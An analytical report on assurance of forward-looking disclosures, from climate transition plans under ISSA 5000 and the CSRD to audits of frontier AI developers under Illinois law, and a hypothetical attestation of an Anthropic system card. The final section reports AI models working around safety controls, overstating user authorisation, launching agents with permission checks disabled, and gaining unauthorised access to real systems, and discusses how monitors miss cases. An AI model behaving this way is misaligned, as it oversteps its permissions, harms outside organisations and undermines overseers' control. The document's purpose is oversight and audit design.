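ISSA 5000 requires the assurance report to describe any significant inherent limitations in preparing the information. In the IAASB's illustrative reports, the passage on a transition plan says that some of the plan's assumptions are about "future events and management’s actions that are not necessarily expected to occur". It also cautions readers not to use the forward-looking information for any purpose other than the one stated. The wording closely follows ISAE 3400's model report on a projection.

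The XRB, New Zealand's reporting standards board, notes that the IAASB also added wording to the assurance report to clarify that practitioners do not assure the outcome of forward-looking information.

These warnings are accurate, but a practitioner could attach them to almost any transition plan. A reader of the glassmaker's report would not learn that the furnaces were the weak point. ISSA 5000 allows the practitioner to make the warning more useful by adding detail about particular uncertainties. However, a warning can't make up for a gap in the plan itself.

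### VINCI's plan and its assurance report

In French practice, an assurance conclusion may cover little of a transition plan. The construction group Vinci published its first CSRD report in its *2024 Universal Registration Document* (2025), with a limited assurance report that PwC signed on 10 February 2025. French practitioners follow H2A's *Guidelines on certification of sustainability reporting and verification of disclosure requirements* (2024), which include a passage on transition plans.

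Under those guidelines, the practitioner assesses whether the information about the plan meets the ESRS. They don't have to conclude whether the plan's objectives are appropriate or ambitious enough. Because the assurance is limited, the practitioner performs specific checks only on selected disclosures, and verifies the transition plan only as far as they consider necessary to reach a conclusion. The reasons for selecting a disclosure include strong public commitments and uncertain forward-looking information, so a prominent plan would be hard to leave out.

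PwC's work on Vinci's spending was more concrete. The ESRS call for companies to relate the investment behind a plan to their Taxonomy figures. PwC applied analytical procedures to the amounts behind those figures and examined a selection of representative activities and projects. It also assessed whether the Taxonomy information was consistent with the rest of the sustainability information.

The environmental group WWF France (2025) reviewed the transition plans of Vinci and nine other large French companies. It found some good practices, but concluded that the plans needed more work to be consistent or credible. WWF judged whether the plans were good enough, a question French practitioners do not have to answer, so its conclusion does not show that PwC made a mistake.

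A company could buy a separate engagement on its transition plan alone. Accountancy Europe expects the practitioner would then look more closely at how the company developed the plan, whether it fits the company's strategy and whether the information is accurate. Even then, the practitioner would not attest that the plan is viable or sufficiently ambitious.

### Missed and abandoned targets

In a 2025 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. They found that 88 companies (8%) had missed their targets and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on them. News media covered only three of the failures. They found no significant stock market reaction to missed targets, although companies had received better press and environmental ratings after announcing their targets.

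The companies that stopped reporting are the greater concern, because investors can learn something about a company's earlier assumptions from a missed target but have nothing to compare when a target disappears.

Assurance could make it harder to change or drop a target without explanation. The ESRS required companies to report their progress in carrying out a transition plan, and ISSA 5000 requires practitioners to evaluate changes from earlier forward-looking information. If the glassmaker moved its target from 2030 to 2035 without explanation, a practitioner who compared the two reports would notice and ask why. No practitioner would make that comparison if the company dropped voluntary assurance at the same time as the target.

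The study does not show that assurance would have reduced the number of missed targets. A useful follow-up after 2030 would compare assured and unassured plans from the same industries and count how many companies reached their targets and how many stopped mentioning them.

### Legal protection for honest forecasts

A company that publishes detailed assumptions gives critics more to sue over if the assumptions turn out wrong. Some countries therefore protect forecasts made in good faith. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally shields a listed company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company attached meaningful warnings to it, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Australia has barred most private lawsuits over transition plans and scenario analysis in its new climate reports for financial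 years starting from 2025 to 2027, but its regulator can still act.

The American protection does not cover false statements about the present. The glassmaker might be protected if it wrongly predicted that the furnaces would be on sale in 2028, but not if it falsely claimed that its board had already approved the money to buy them. A practitioner has to draw a similar line between commitments on record and expectations that nobody can verify. A specific warning about the furnaces would protect the company better than a general one and be more useful to readers.

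People disagree about whether companies need more protection. The UK government consulted in 2025 on how to make large financial firms and listed companies adopt plans aligned with 1.5°C. In its response, ClientEarth (2025), an environmental law charity, argued that people often overstate the legal risks of disclosing a plan, and that disclosure can help directors show they have met their duties. Companies may not find this very reassuring, because ClientEarth takes companies to court over climate issues. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to publish a vaguer plan, and a practitioner can check little in a plan that has no testable assumptions.

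### Discipline or false credibility

Supporters of assurance believe it makes companies plan more carefully. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), which ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, and members of its transition plan coalition have called for independent third parties to assess transition plans. Euroclear's sustainability chief expects that stakeholders will eventually insist on assurance of the plans' assumptions and commitments. For example, a practitioner who checked the glassmaker's plan before publication could, without predicting anything, catch the double-counted electricity, the conflicting sales forecasts and the investment that the board had not approved.

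There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The AMF found that transition plans in the first French CSRD reports were more consistent than those under the earlier rules. But the reporting standards and the assurance requirement changed at the same time, so either could explain the improvement.

The main objection is that readers may take a clean conclusion as support for the target. If a company promises net zero by 2050 and a practitioner assures its report, for example, readers may infer that the company will get there. ACCA and CA ANZ list this among common misconceptions but do not measure how many readers believe it. The risk is greater if the practitioner gives one conclusion on a report of several hundred pages, because the warning about the plan may be many pages away from the promise it qualifies.

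Cost is another objection. Grant Thornton, commenting on Australia's proposed timetable, warned that including transition plans and figures for climate risks would make assurance more expensive. The necessary skills may also be scarce. The Climateworks Centre (2024), a climate research group at Monash University, asked for standards and auditor training on what makes a plan credible.

The objection about false credibility is strongest when a practitioner gives a single conclusion on the whole plan. The practitioner could instead give reasonable assurance on the glassmaker's baseline, contracts and approved spending, and on the arithmetic that connects the measures to the target. They could then give a separate conclusion, with limited assurance, on the assumptions, and state in the same sentence that it depends on hydrogen furnaces being on sale by January 2028. ISSA 5000 already allows one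 report to combine the two levels. An investor reading the report would know that the practitioner had found firm commitments behind a cut of 30%, but no evidence that the company could be sure of reaching 50%. A practitioner could divide a developer's forecast of an AI model's dangers in the same way.

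## The audits that frontier AI developers now face

Frontier developers in the United States face two new kinds of audit. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Neither arrangement specifies how confident an auditor must be before signing. The EU does specify this for its audits of large online platforms, which also involve difficult judgments about risk.

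### The developers Illinois covers

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit applies only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains an equally powerful model must publish some basic facts about it but doesn't need an auditor.

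The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or evading its developer's control. A model that helped criminals steal $2 billion through a million separate frauds would probably fall outside the definition.

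### What the auditor examines

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the Act. The text is narrower, because it requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which is Section 10. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally;
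- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

The audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15. The auditor would still check whether the developer followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, since the framework has to describe them. But an auditor following the text closely would not have to search for incidents that the developer failed to report. This may be an oversight, since Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own rules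 only if, among other conditions, the federal law requires independent audits of incident reporting.

The audit comes closest to attesting a risk report when it checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If a developer writes that its model poses a very low risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests two weeks earlier suggested otherwise, the auditor should treat the statement as a likely violation. The Act exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor can check whether the evidence the developer had at the time supported the statement, and doesn't have to establish how large the risk is. As with the manufacturer's estimate of supplier emissions, a developer can be wrong about the risk without having broken the rules.

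### Comparison with the CSRD

The Act leaves open several matters that the EU settled, at least in part, before it required assurance of sustainability reports.

| | CSRD | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Level of assurance | Limited | Not specified |
| Criteria | The ESRS | The Act's own duties, plus a framework that the developer writes |
| Materiality | The practitioner considers what could affect readers' decisions | The auditor reports "material deviations", which the Act does not define |
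| Who may do the work | Statutory auditors and, where a member state allows it, other audit firms and accredited providers | Any independent third party with "demonstrated competence" |
| Oversight of the auditor | National regulators inspect and can sanction practitioners | No body has this task |

The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is the closest it comes to setting a level of assurance. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which require reasonable assurance. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has separate standards for attesting other matters, which do not allow limited assurance on compliance with a law or on internal controls. An accounting firm would therefore probably have to give reasonable assurance, or list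 the checks it performed without giving a conclusion.

Those rules do not bind technical firms outside the accounting profession, and such a firm might give more weight to "best practices" in testing models. Two developers could therefore receive the same finding even though their auditors did very different amounts of work. The Act reduces this problem by requiring auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, much as a limited assurance report must summarise the work performed. *Frontier AI Auditing* has proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, but the Act does not use that scale or any other.

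The Act also does not require the developer to state that it has complied, so the audit resembles a direct engagement more than an attestation. A developer could change this by publishing a signed statement of compliance for the auditor to check. Readers would then know which executive took responsibility for the claim.

### A framework the developer writes for itself

The Act specifies which subjects developers' frameworks must cover but sets few minimum standards for those subjects. For example, a developer must explain in its framework how it defines a dangerous capability, but it chooses the threshold itself.

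Suppose one developer promises to run a named biology test on every model before release and to delay any model that scores above 60%. An auditor can check this by comparing the test logs with the release dates. Another developer that promises to "conduct appropriate testing and consider the results" could release almost anything and still comply. The Act penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise.

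An auditor applying ISSA 5000's reliability test would object to the second promise, because competent auditors could disagree about what testing is appropriate. The presumption that criteria set by law are suitable should not extend to the framework's promises, because the company writes the framework, even though the law requires it.

Developers may also change their frameworks. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a model scores 68% and the developer raises its threshold from 60% to 75% a week before release. The auditor can confirm that the change came before release and that the developer gave its reasons in time. The auditor can also describe this sequence in the audit report, and that description might be the most useful part of the report. But the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether 75% is safe.

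### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe any material deviations and suggest improvements. The Act gives no percentage or other test for substantial compliance or for what makes a deviation material.

If a framework requires ten safety tests on each of four new models and the developer runs 39 of the 40, it has met 97.5% of the requirement. But the missing test might be the biological weapons test on the most capable model, and readers would want to know about that even if the other 39 were perfect. An auditor should therefore set materiality separately for different duties, as ISSA 5000 practitioners do for different disclosures, and treat some single omissions as material regardless of the overall compliance rate.

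The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the Act's requirements. This could reveal weaknesses that have not yet caused a violation. An auditor might find that the safety team has formal authority to delay a release, but that the head of product overruled it all three times it tried. If the framework allows the head of product to do this, the developer may have complied with it each time, but the control would still be weak.

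### Competence and independence

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring outside specialists. Unlike ISSA 5000, the Act does not require the lead auditor to understand the subject well enough to challenge those specialists, although "best practices" may imply it. No licence or register exists, so the developer initially decides whether a firm is competent.

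The developer may choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must describe how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have.

These rules leave some difficult cases. An evaluator who used to work for the developer might still own $2 million of its shares. If the evaluator's firm has no financial interest in the developer, the Act seems to require that the shares be disclosed, but not that the evaluator leave the team. A firm could also help design a developer's safety controls in January and audit them in September. The word "independent" and professional standards may rule this out, but the Act has no explicit ban like the one in the CSRD. It also doesn't limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer.

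### Access, redactions and working papers

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor who can only read test logs can check that the published scores match them. The auditor would have to rerun some of the tests to find out whether the logs are right, as the back-checking engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

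The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and the copying or removal of documents. These restrictions are reasonable, because a stolen file on a model's dangerous capabilities could cause harm. But if the auditor cannot keep adequate notes, nobody can examine the work later. The auditor could leave a sealed file at the developer's offices, but the Act requires the developer to keep only the full audit report, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

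Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The auditor can check the redactions in the developer's earlier documents, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so no independent party checks those redactions before publication.

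The attorney general and the state agency also receive the redacted copy. They may ask for access to the report, but the developer can withhold the same passages. A lawsuit might force the developer to reveal more, but the state would first need a reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted passages.

### Penalties and the first audit

Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making a materially misleading statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, a company would spend less by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, not counting the harm to its reputation.

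The Act sets these penalties for developers but none for an auditor who signs a careless report. Nobody can disqualify that auditor either, whereas Europe's accreditation bodies can disqualify emissions verifiers. A client that felt misled could sue for breach of contract, but is unlikely to do so because its audit was too favourable.

The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor that started work that month would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first informative reports may not appear until 2029.

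### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stan lists xAI under SpaceX.

The two-page text commits the companies to four layers of control. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). An internal team will check that the monitoring and other controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess them too. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

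The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

Stan reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these deadlines applies to the auditors' findings.

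This order is awkward for an assurance practitioner, who has to establish that the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement. If the auditor signs a contract on 31 December and the company adopts its minimum standards a month later, the auditor will have agreed to check controls against standards that did not yet exist. If the auditor spent January advising the company on the standards, it would then be auditing its own advice. It would be better for the company to hire the auditor in December on terms that let the auditor withdraw if the standards turn out to be too vague.

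The commitment also leaves the scope of the audit largely open. A company could hire an external auditor to spend three weeks checking that five monitoring systems are switched on, or it could give a team of twelve external auditors access to its staff and models all year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

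In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly complains that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the pact as only a start.

The accord sends the auditor's report to the board committee. Unless the company publishes more, investors and the public will know only that an audit took place. The board could still act on the findings, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

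### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have offered outsiders more access than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cited the accord as one reason for the arrangement. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

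Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff directly. They could learn that the developer ran a test five times and reported the best result, whereas an auditor who arrives once a year might see only the final test results.

One disadvantage is that an evaluator who works beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their assumptions. Evaluators also do not have to state a conclusion about a particular document, so readers may find it hard to tell which of the developer's statements have been checked.

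More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish and to have no other significant business with the developer. The second condition is stricter than the Illinois rule on financial interests. A consultancy that earned large fees from installing a developer's models for customers would fail it, even if neither firm owned shares in the other.

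The signatories also want each company to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. If four evaluators judge a safeguard adequate and a fifth does not, readers would learn more from the dissent and its reasons than from a joint statement that the safeguard is adequate. Assurance reports normally give a single conclusion, which hides any disagreement within the assurance team.

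In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. A company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it, so one test will be what happens after METR publishes a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

### Bills in other states and in Congress

Lawmakers in other states have proposed parts of the system that Illinois left out. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Virginia's legislators considered outside verification in HB 797. Morrison Foerster describe the Illinois requirement as the first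 in any state, so none of these measures had made audits of frontier developers compulsory by July 2026.

AB 1405 would complement the Illinois law best. A register of auditors gives people a place to send complaints and lets a regulator remove the worst firms, although being listed does not show that an auditor is good. SB 813 is riskier, because a developer whose certificate protects it in court has a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

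The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI. The "IE" in its name stands for "independent evaluation". An earlier Senate proposal, the VET AI Act, would have directed the government's standards institute to write voluntary guidelines for outside checks on AI systems. Congress has passed neither bill. Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump opposed legislation.

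Companies could eventually choose to follow a federal law instead of undergoing the Illinois audit, but only if Illinois considers the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord would not qualify in its current form because it sets no rules for reporting safety incidents.

### Reasonable assurance from the first year: the Digital Services Act

The EU set stricter audit rules for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's detailed rules, adopted in 2023, require reasonable assurance starting with the first audit. They also include a version of the audit risk model and require auditors to set materiality thresholds.

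Many of the duties require judgment. A platform must assess how its service could harm elections, public health or children's wellbeing, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response. These duties are more like a frontier developer's than the duty to report emissions is, because they concern harms that are hard to measure and may not have happened yet.

For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that passes on 79 duties and fails on one gets the same overall opinion as one that fails on 40. Readers have to look at the separate conclusions to tell the two apart. This format is still more informative than the Illinois finding of substantial compliance, which could describe either a perfect record or one with a few serious lapses.

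The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Auditors found that they complied with many of their duties but reported breaches at some platforms. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The results varied much more than those of the first CSRD reports, in which practitioners qualified very few conclusions.

The higher level of assurance may explain some of the difference, but the subject of the audit probably matters too. A company can correct an understated emissions figure before publication, but a platform cannot undo a past failure to answer users' complaints. The same will be true in Illinois of a developer that released a model without a promised test. Several years of clean compliance audits would therefore be more surprising than several years of clean conclusions on sustainability reports.

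Requiring reasonable assurance did not solve the problem of vague criteria. The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose the law requires a platform to handle complaints in a timely manner and the platform takes this to mean within 48 hours. An auditor can establish with high confidence that the platform met this limit for 95% of complaints. Whether 48 hours is timely is still a matter of judgment, and checking more complaints would not settle it. An auditor of a developer's framework would have the same difficulty with a danger threshold.

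The EU protects the audit better than Illinois in two ways: an audit firm may not have sold the platform other services on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and it may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. A platform may remove confidential passages from the published report, but it must send the complete version to the regulators. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for misleading users with its verification badges.

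### Whether audits should wait for standards

Supporters of the Illinois law see it as a way to stop companies from judging themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. California and New York require developers to publish documents about their safety practices, but readers have little means of checking them.

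The blog anintent.pages.dev quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". It also reports an objection from NetChoice, a technology trade association, that the field has no recognised auditing standards or certified auditors.

NetChoice is largely right about the present. Anthropic, which supports embedded evaluation, acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. The shortage of people is probably more serious than the shortage of firms. Illinois will need far fewer audits than the EU needs for its sustainability reports, but many of those who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for the developers or recently did. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to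 build capacity. That could help considerably, but it would also make much of the profession dependent on money from a company it audits.

The lack of standards is a weaker reason to reject the law. The EU's sustainability practitioners managed without a common standard at first, though their work was somewhat less consistent as a result. Private standards for AI are also beginning to appear. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, an AI certification organisation, that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Accountants have experience of checking whether controls work, and the Illinois audit could use that experience immediately for the part that covers controls.

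Illinois left almost 18 months between signing the law and requiring the first audit, but it has not assigned anyone to write a standard in that time. The state agency has until January 2029, after the first audit year has ended, to publish recommended changes to the Act. It would take less work to publish guidance during 2027 on a few basic questions: which level of assurance to give on each duty, when a single missed test is material, and what an auditor should sign if the developer refuses access. This guidance could not keep every test up to date, but none of these questions depends on which tests are current.

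## An AI risk report put through an assurance engagement

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two versions of a new model. A system card is a technical report on how a developer has tested a model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is over 200 pages long and updates the catastrophic risk assessments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before.

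Suppose Anthropic hired a practitioner to attest the card. The draft conclusions below are illustrations written for this report. No practitioner has signed them, and they assume the practitioner did the work described and found nothing wrong.

### What the practitioner would accept

The practitioner would follow ISAE 3000 and take the main criteria from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for catastrophic risks. Because Anthropic wrote the RSP, the practitioner cannot presume the criteria are suitable.

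Some of Anthropic's capability thresholds are hard to apply consistently. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second. Two competent biologists could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model "functionally replaces" an expert. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model was below CB-2 but asked what score would have put it above.

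The practitioner would therefore refuse to give one conclusion on the whole card and would instead offer conclusions on particular statements. They would also have to avoid covering only the good results, which would mislead readers. Anthropic discloses in the card, for example, that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models.

Four of the five statements in the table come from the system card. The forecast comes from the Risk Report.

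| Kind of claim | What Anthropic states | Assurance that seems attainable |
|---|---|---|
| Past fact | It ran the evaluations on the final version of the model, unless it says otherwise | Reasonable |
| Process | It assesses models against the RSP's risk thresholds and publishes the findings | Reasonable, for the steps it took |
| Measured rate | Monitoring caught certain unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Reasonable, for the rate of detection |
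| Judgment | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | None on the judgment; limited on the account of the evidence |
| Forecast | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment | Limited, on the assumptions |

### Whether the evaluations took place

Under the criteria for the first claim, each evaluation in the card must have a complete run, with the settings the card describes, on the version Anthropic released.

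Developers save many versions of a model during training, so the practitioner must first establish which one each test used. The practitioner could do this by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered. The next step would be to match the published scores to the logs. Anthropic keeps those logs itself, so the practitioner should also rerun a sample of the tests. Scores vary a little by chance, and several reruns would show how large a gap between published and rerun scores is normal.

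The practitioner also needs records of computing usage to look for runs that Anthropic did not report, because a run's logs can be accurate even if Anthropic hand-picked the run.

The card covers dozens of evaluations, not thousands, so the practitioner could check all of them. A possible conclusion is:

> In our opinion, Anthropic ran the evaluations listed in the appendix on the final version of the model, except where the system card states otherwise, and reported their results accurately in all material respects.

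The same check is harder for an unreleased model, such as Model 2, which the Risk Report also covers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Nobody outside the company can repeat that test unless Anthropic provides the model.

### Whether Anthropic followed its framework

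For the process claim, the practitioner has to establish which version of the RSP applied on which date. The August Risk Report lists several changes since the previous one, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. The practitioner would turn the applicable version into a list of steps and look for dated evidence of each, such as minutes, approvals and comments from staff who objected.

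One part of the framework does not reduce to steps. Whether Anthropic followed its rules can depend on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and outsiders have disagreed with the company about that. The conclusion should leave it out:

> In our opinion, Anthropic completed the assessment steps listed in the appendix, under the version of the RSP then in force, before it released the model. We give no opinion on whether the model had crossed any capability threshold.

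The second sentence excludes what many readers most want to know. But without it, they could reasonably read the first sentence as agreement that the model was below every threshold.

### A measured rate and its margin of error

Anthropic monitors how its staff use new models. It found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally starting other AI agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

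To recount the cases, the practitioner needs definitions of the behaviours, the period and the responses that count. Accounting for the cases a monitor misses is harder. To estimate the share it catches, the practitioner could plant 200 known cases in the records. If the monitor flagged 120, it would have caught 60%, and a detected rate of 0.01% would suggest a true rate of about 0.017%. The true rate could be higher still if real cases are harder to spot than planted ones.

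> In our opinion, the monitoring system detected the described behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored during the period. This rate excludes cases that the system missed and does not apply to other uses of the model.

Rates from tests also have a margin of error. In a hypothetical 1,000 trials with 31 failures, the observed rate is 3.1%, and the standard error measures how much that rate would vary from one set of trials to another:

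standard error = √(0.031 × 0.969 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.55 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives an interval from about 2.2% to 4.4%.

A result with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure rule out rates above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not rates just below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same upper limit.

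These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials were 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each. If the model tends to respond the same way each time it is given a scenario, the repeats add little information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between repeats, the 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.4% and 6.9%.

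More trials would narrow the interval, but only for the conditions tested. If every trial gave the model a coding task with no internet access, neither 31 failures in 1,000 trials nor none in 300 bounds its failure rate with internet access. The calculation assumes the trials are a random sample of the situations that matter, but nobody can randomly sample situations that have not arisen yet.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the conditions it runs under. In a government test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the earlier Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with an interval of roughly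 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. This rate does not conflict with the 0.01% figure, which covers a different model and different behaviours, but a reader who knew only the lower rate could badly misjudge what such a model might do in a less controlled setting.

### The judgment that the risk is low

Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as low. To attest this, a practitioner would need a definition of "low" that different people would apply the same way. If it meant a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 per year, proving it directly would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, by the shortcut above.

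Anthropic relies on an argument instead. Its August Risk Report makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its list of threats is sufficient. A practitioner can check many of the facts behind these claims, but there are no criteria for judging whether those facts show that the risk is "low". This rules out both limited and reasonable assurance.

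The practitioner can still examine whether Anthropic has described its evidence fairly. This matters because Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The judgment therefore rests partly on a complete list of incidents.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a further set of records in August while assembling evidence for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and that one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

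A practitioner could not verify that result by random sampling. If they read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged records and found nothing, the rate of missed incidents could still be near 0.1%, or about 470,000 records. They would do better to plant known incidents, as with the monitor, and to compare the list with complaints from outside organisations. They would also ask whether the people who approved the card on 1 September knew about the fourth incident, which Anthropic published eight days later.

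> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the system card omits evidence, known to Anthropic when it was published, that would materially weaken its stated reasons for rating the risk low. We do not give a conclusion on whether the risk is low.

### The forecast that safeguards will hold

In the Risk Report, Anthropic forecasts that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, and from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It forecasts that they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally.

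The criteria would have to include the assumptions behind these words, for example that monitoring stays on and staff review changes to important code. The practitioner can confirm that the safeguards exist, test them, and check how quickly Anthropic has fixed earlier failures. As with a transition plan, they can then give a cautious conclusion on whether the assumptions are reasonable.

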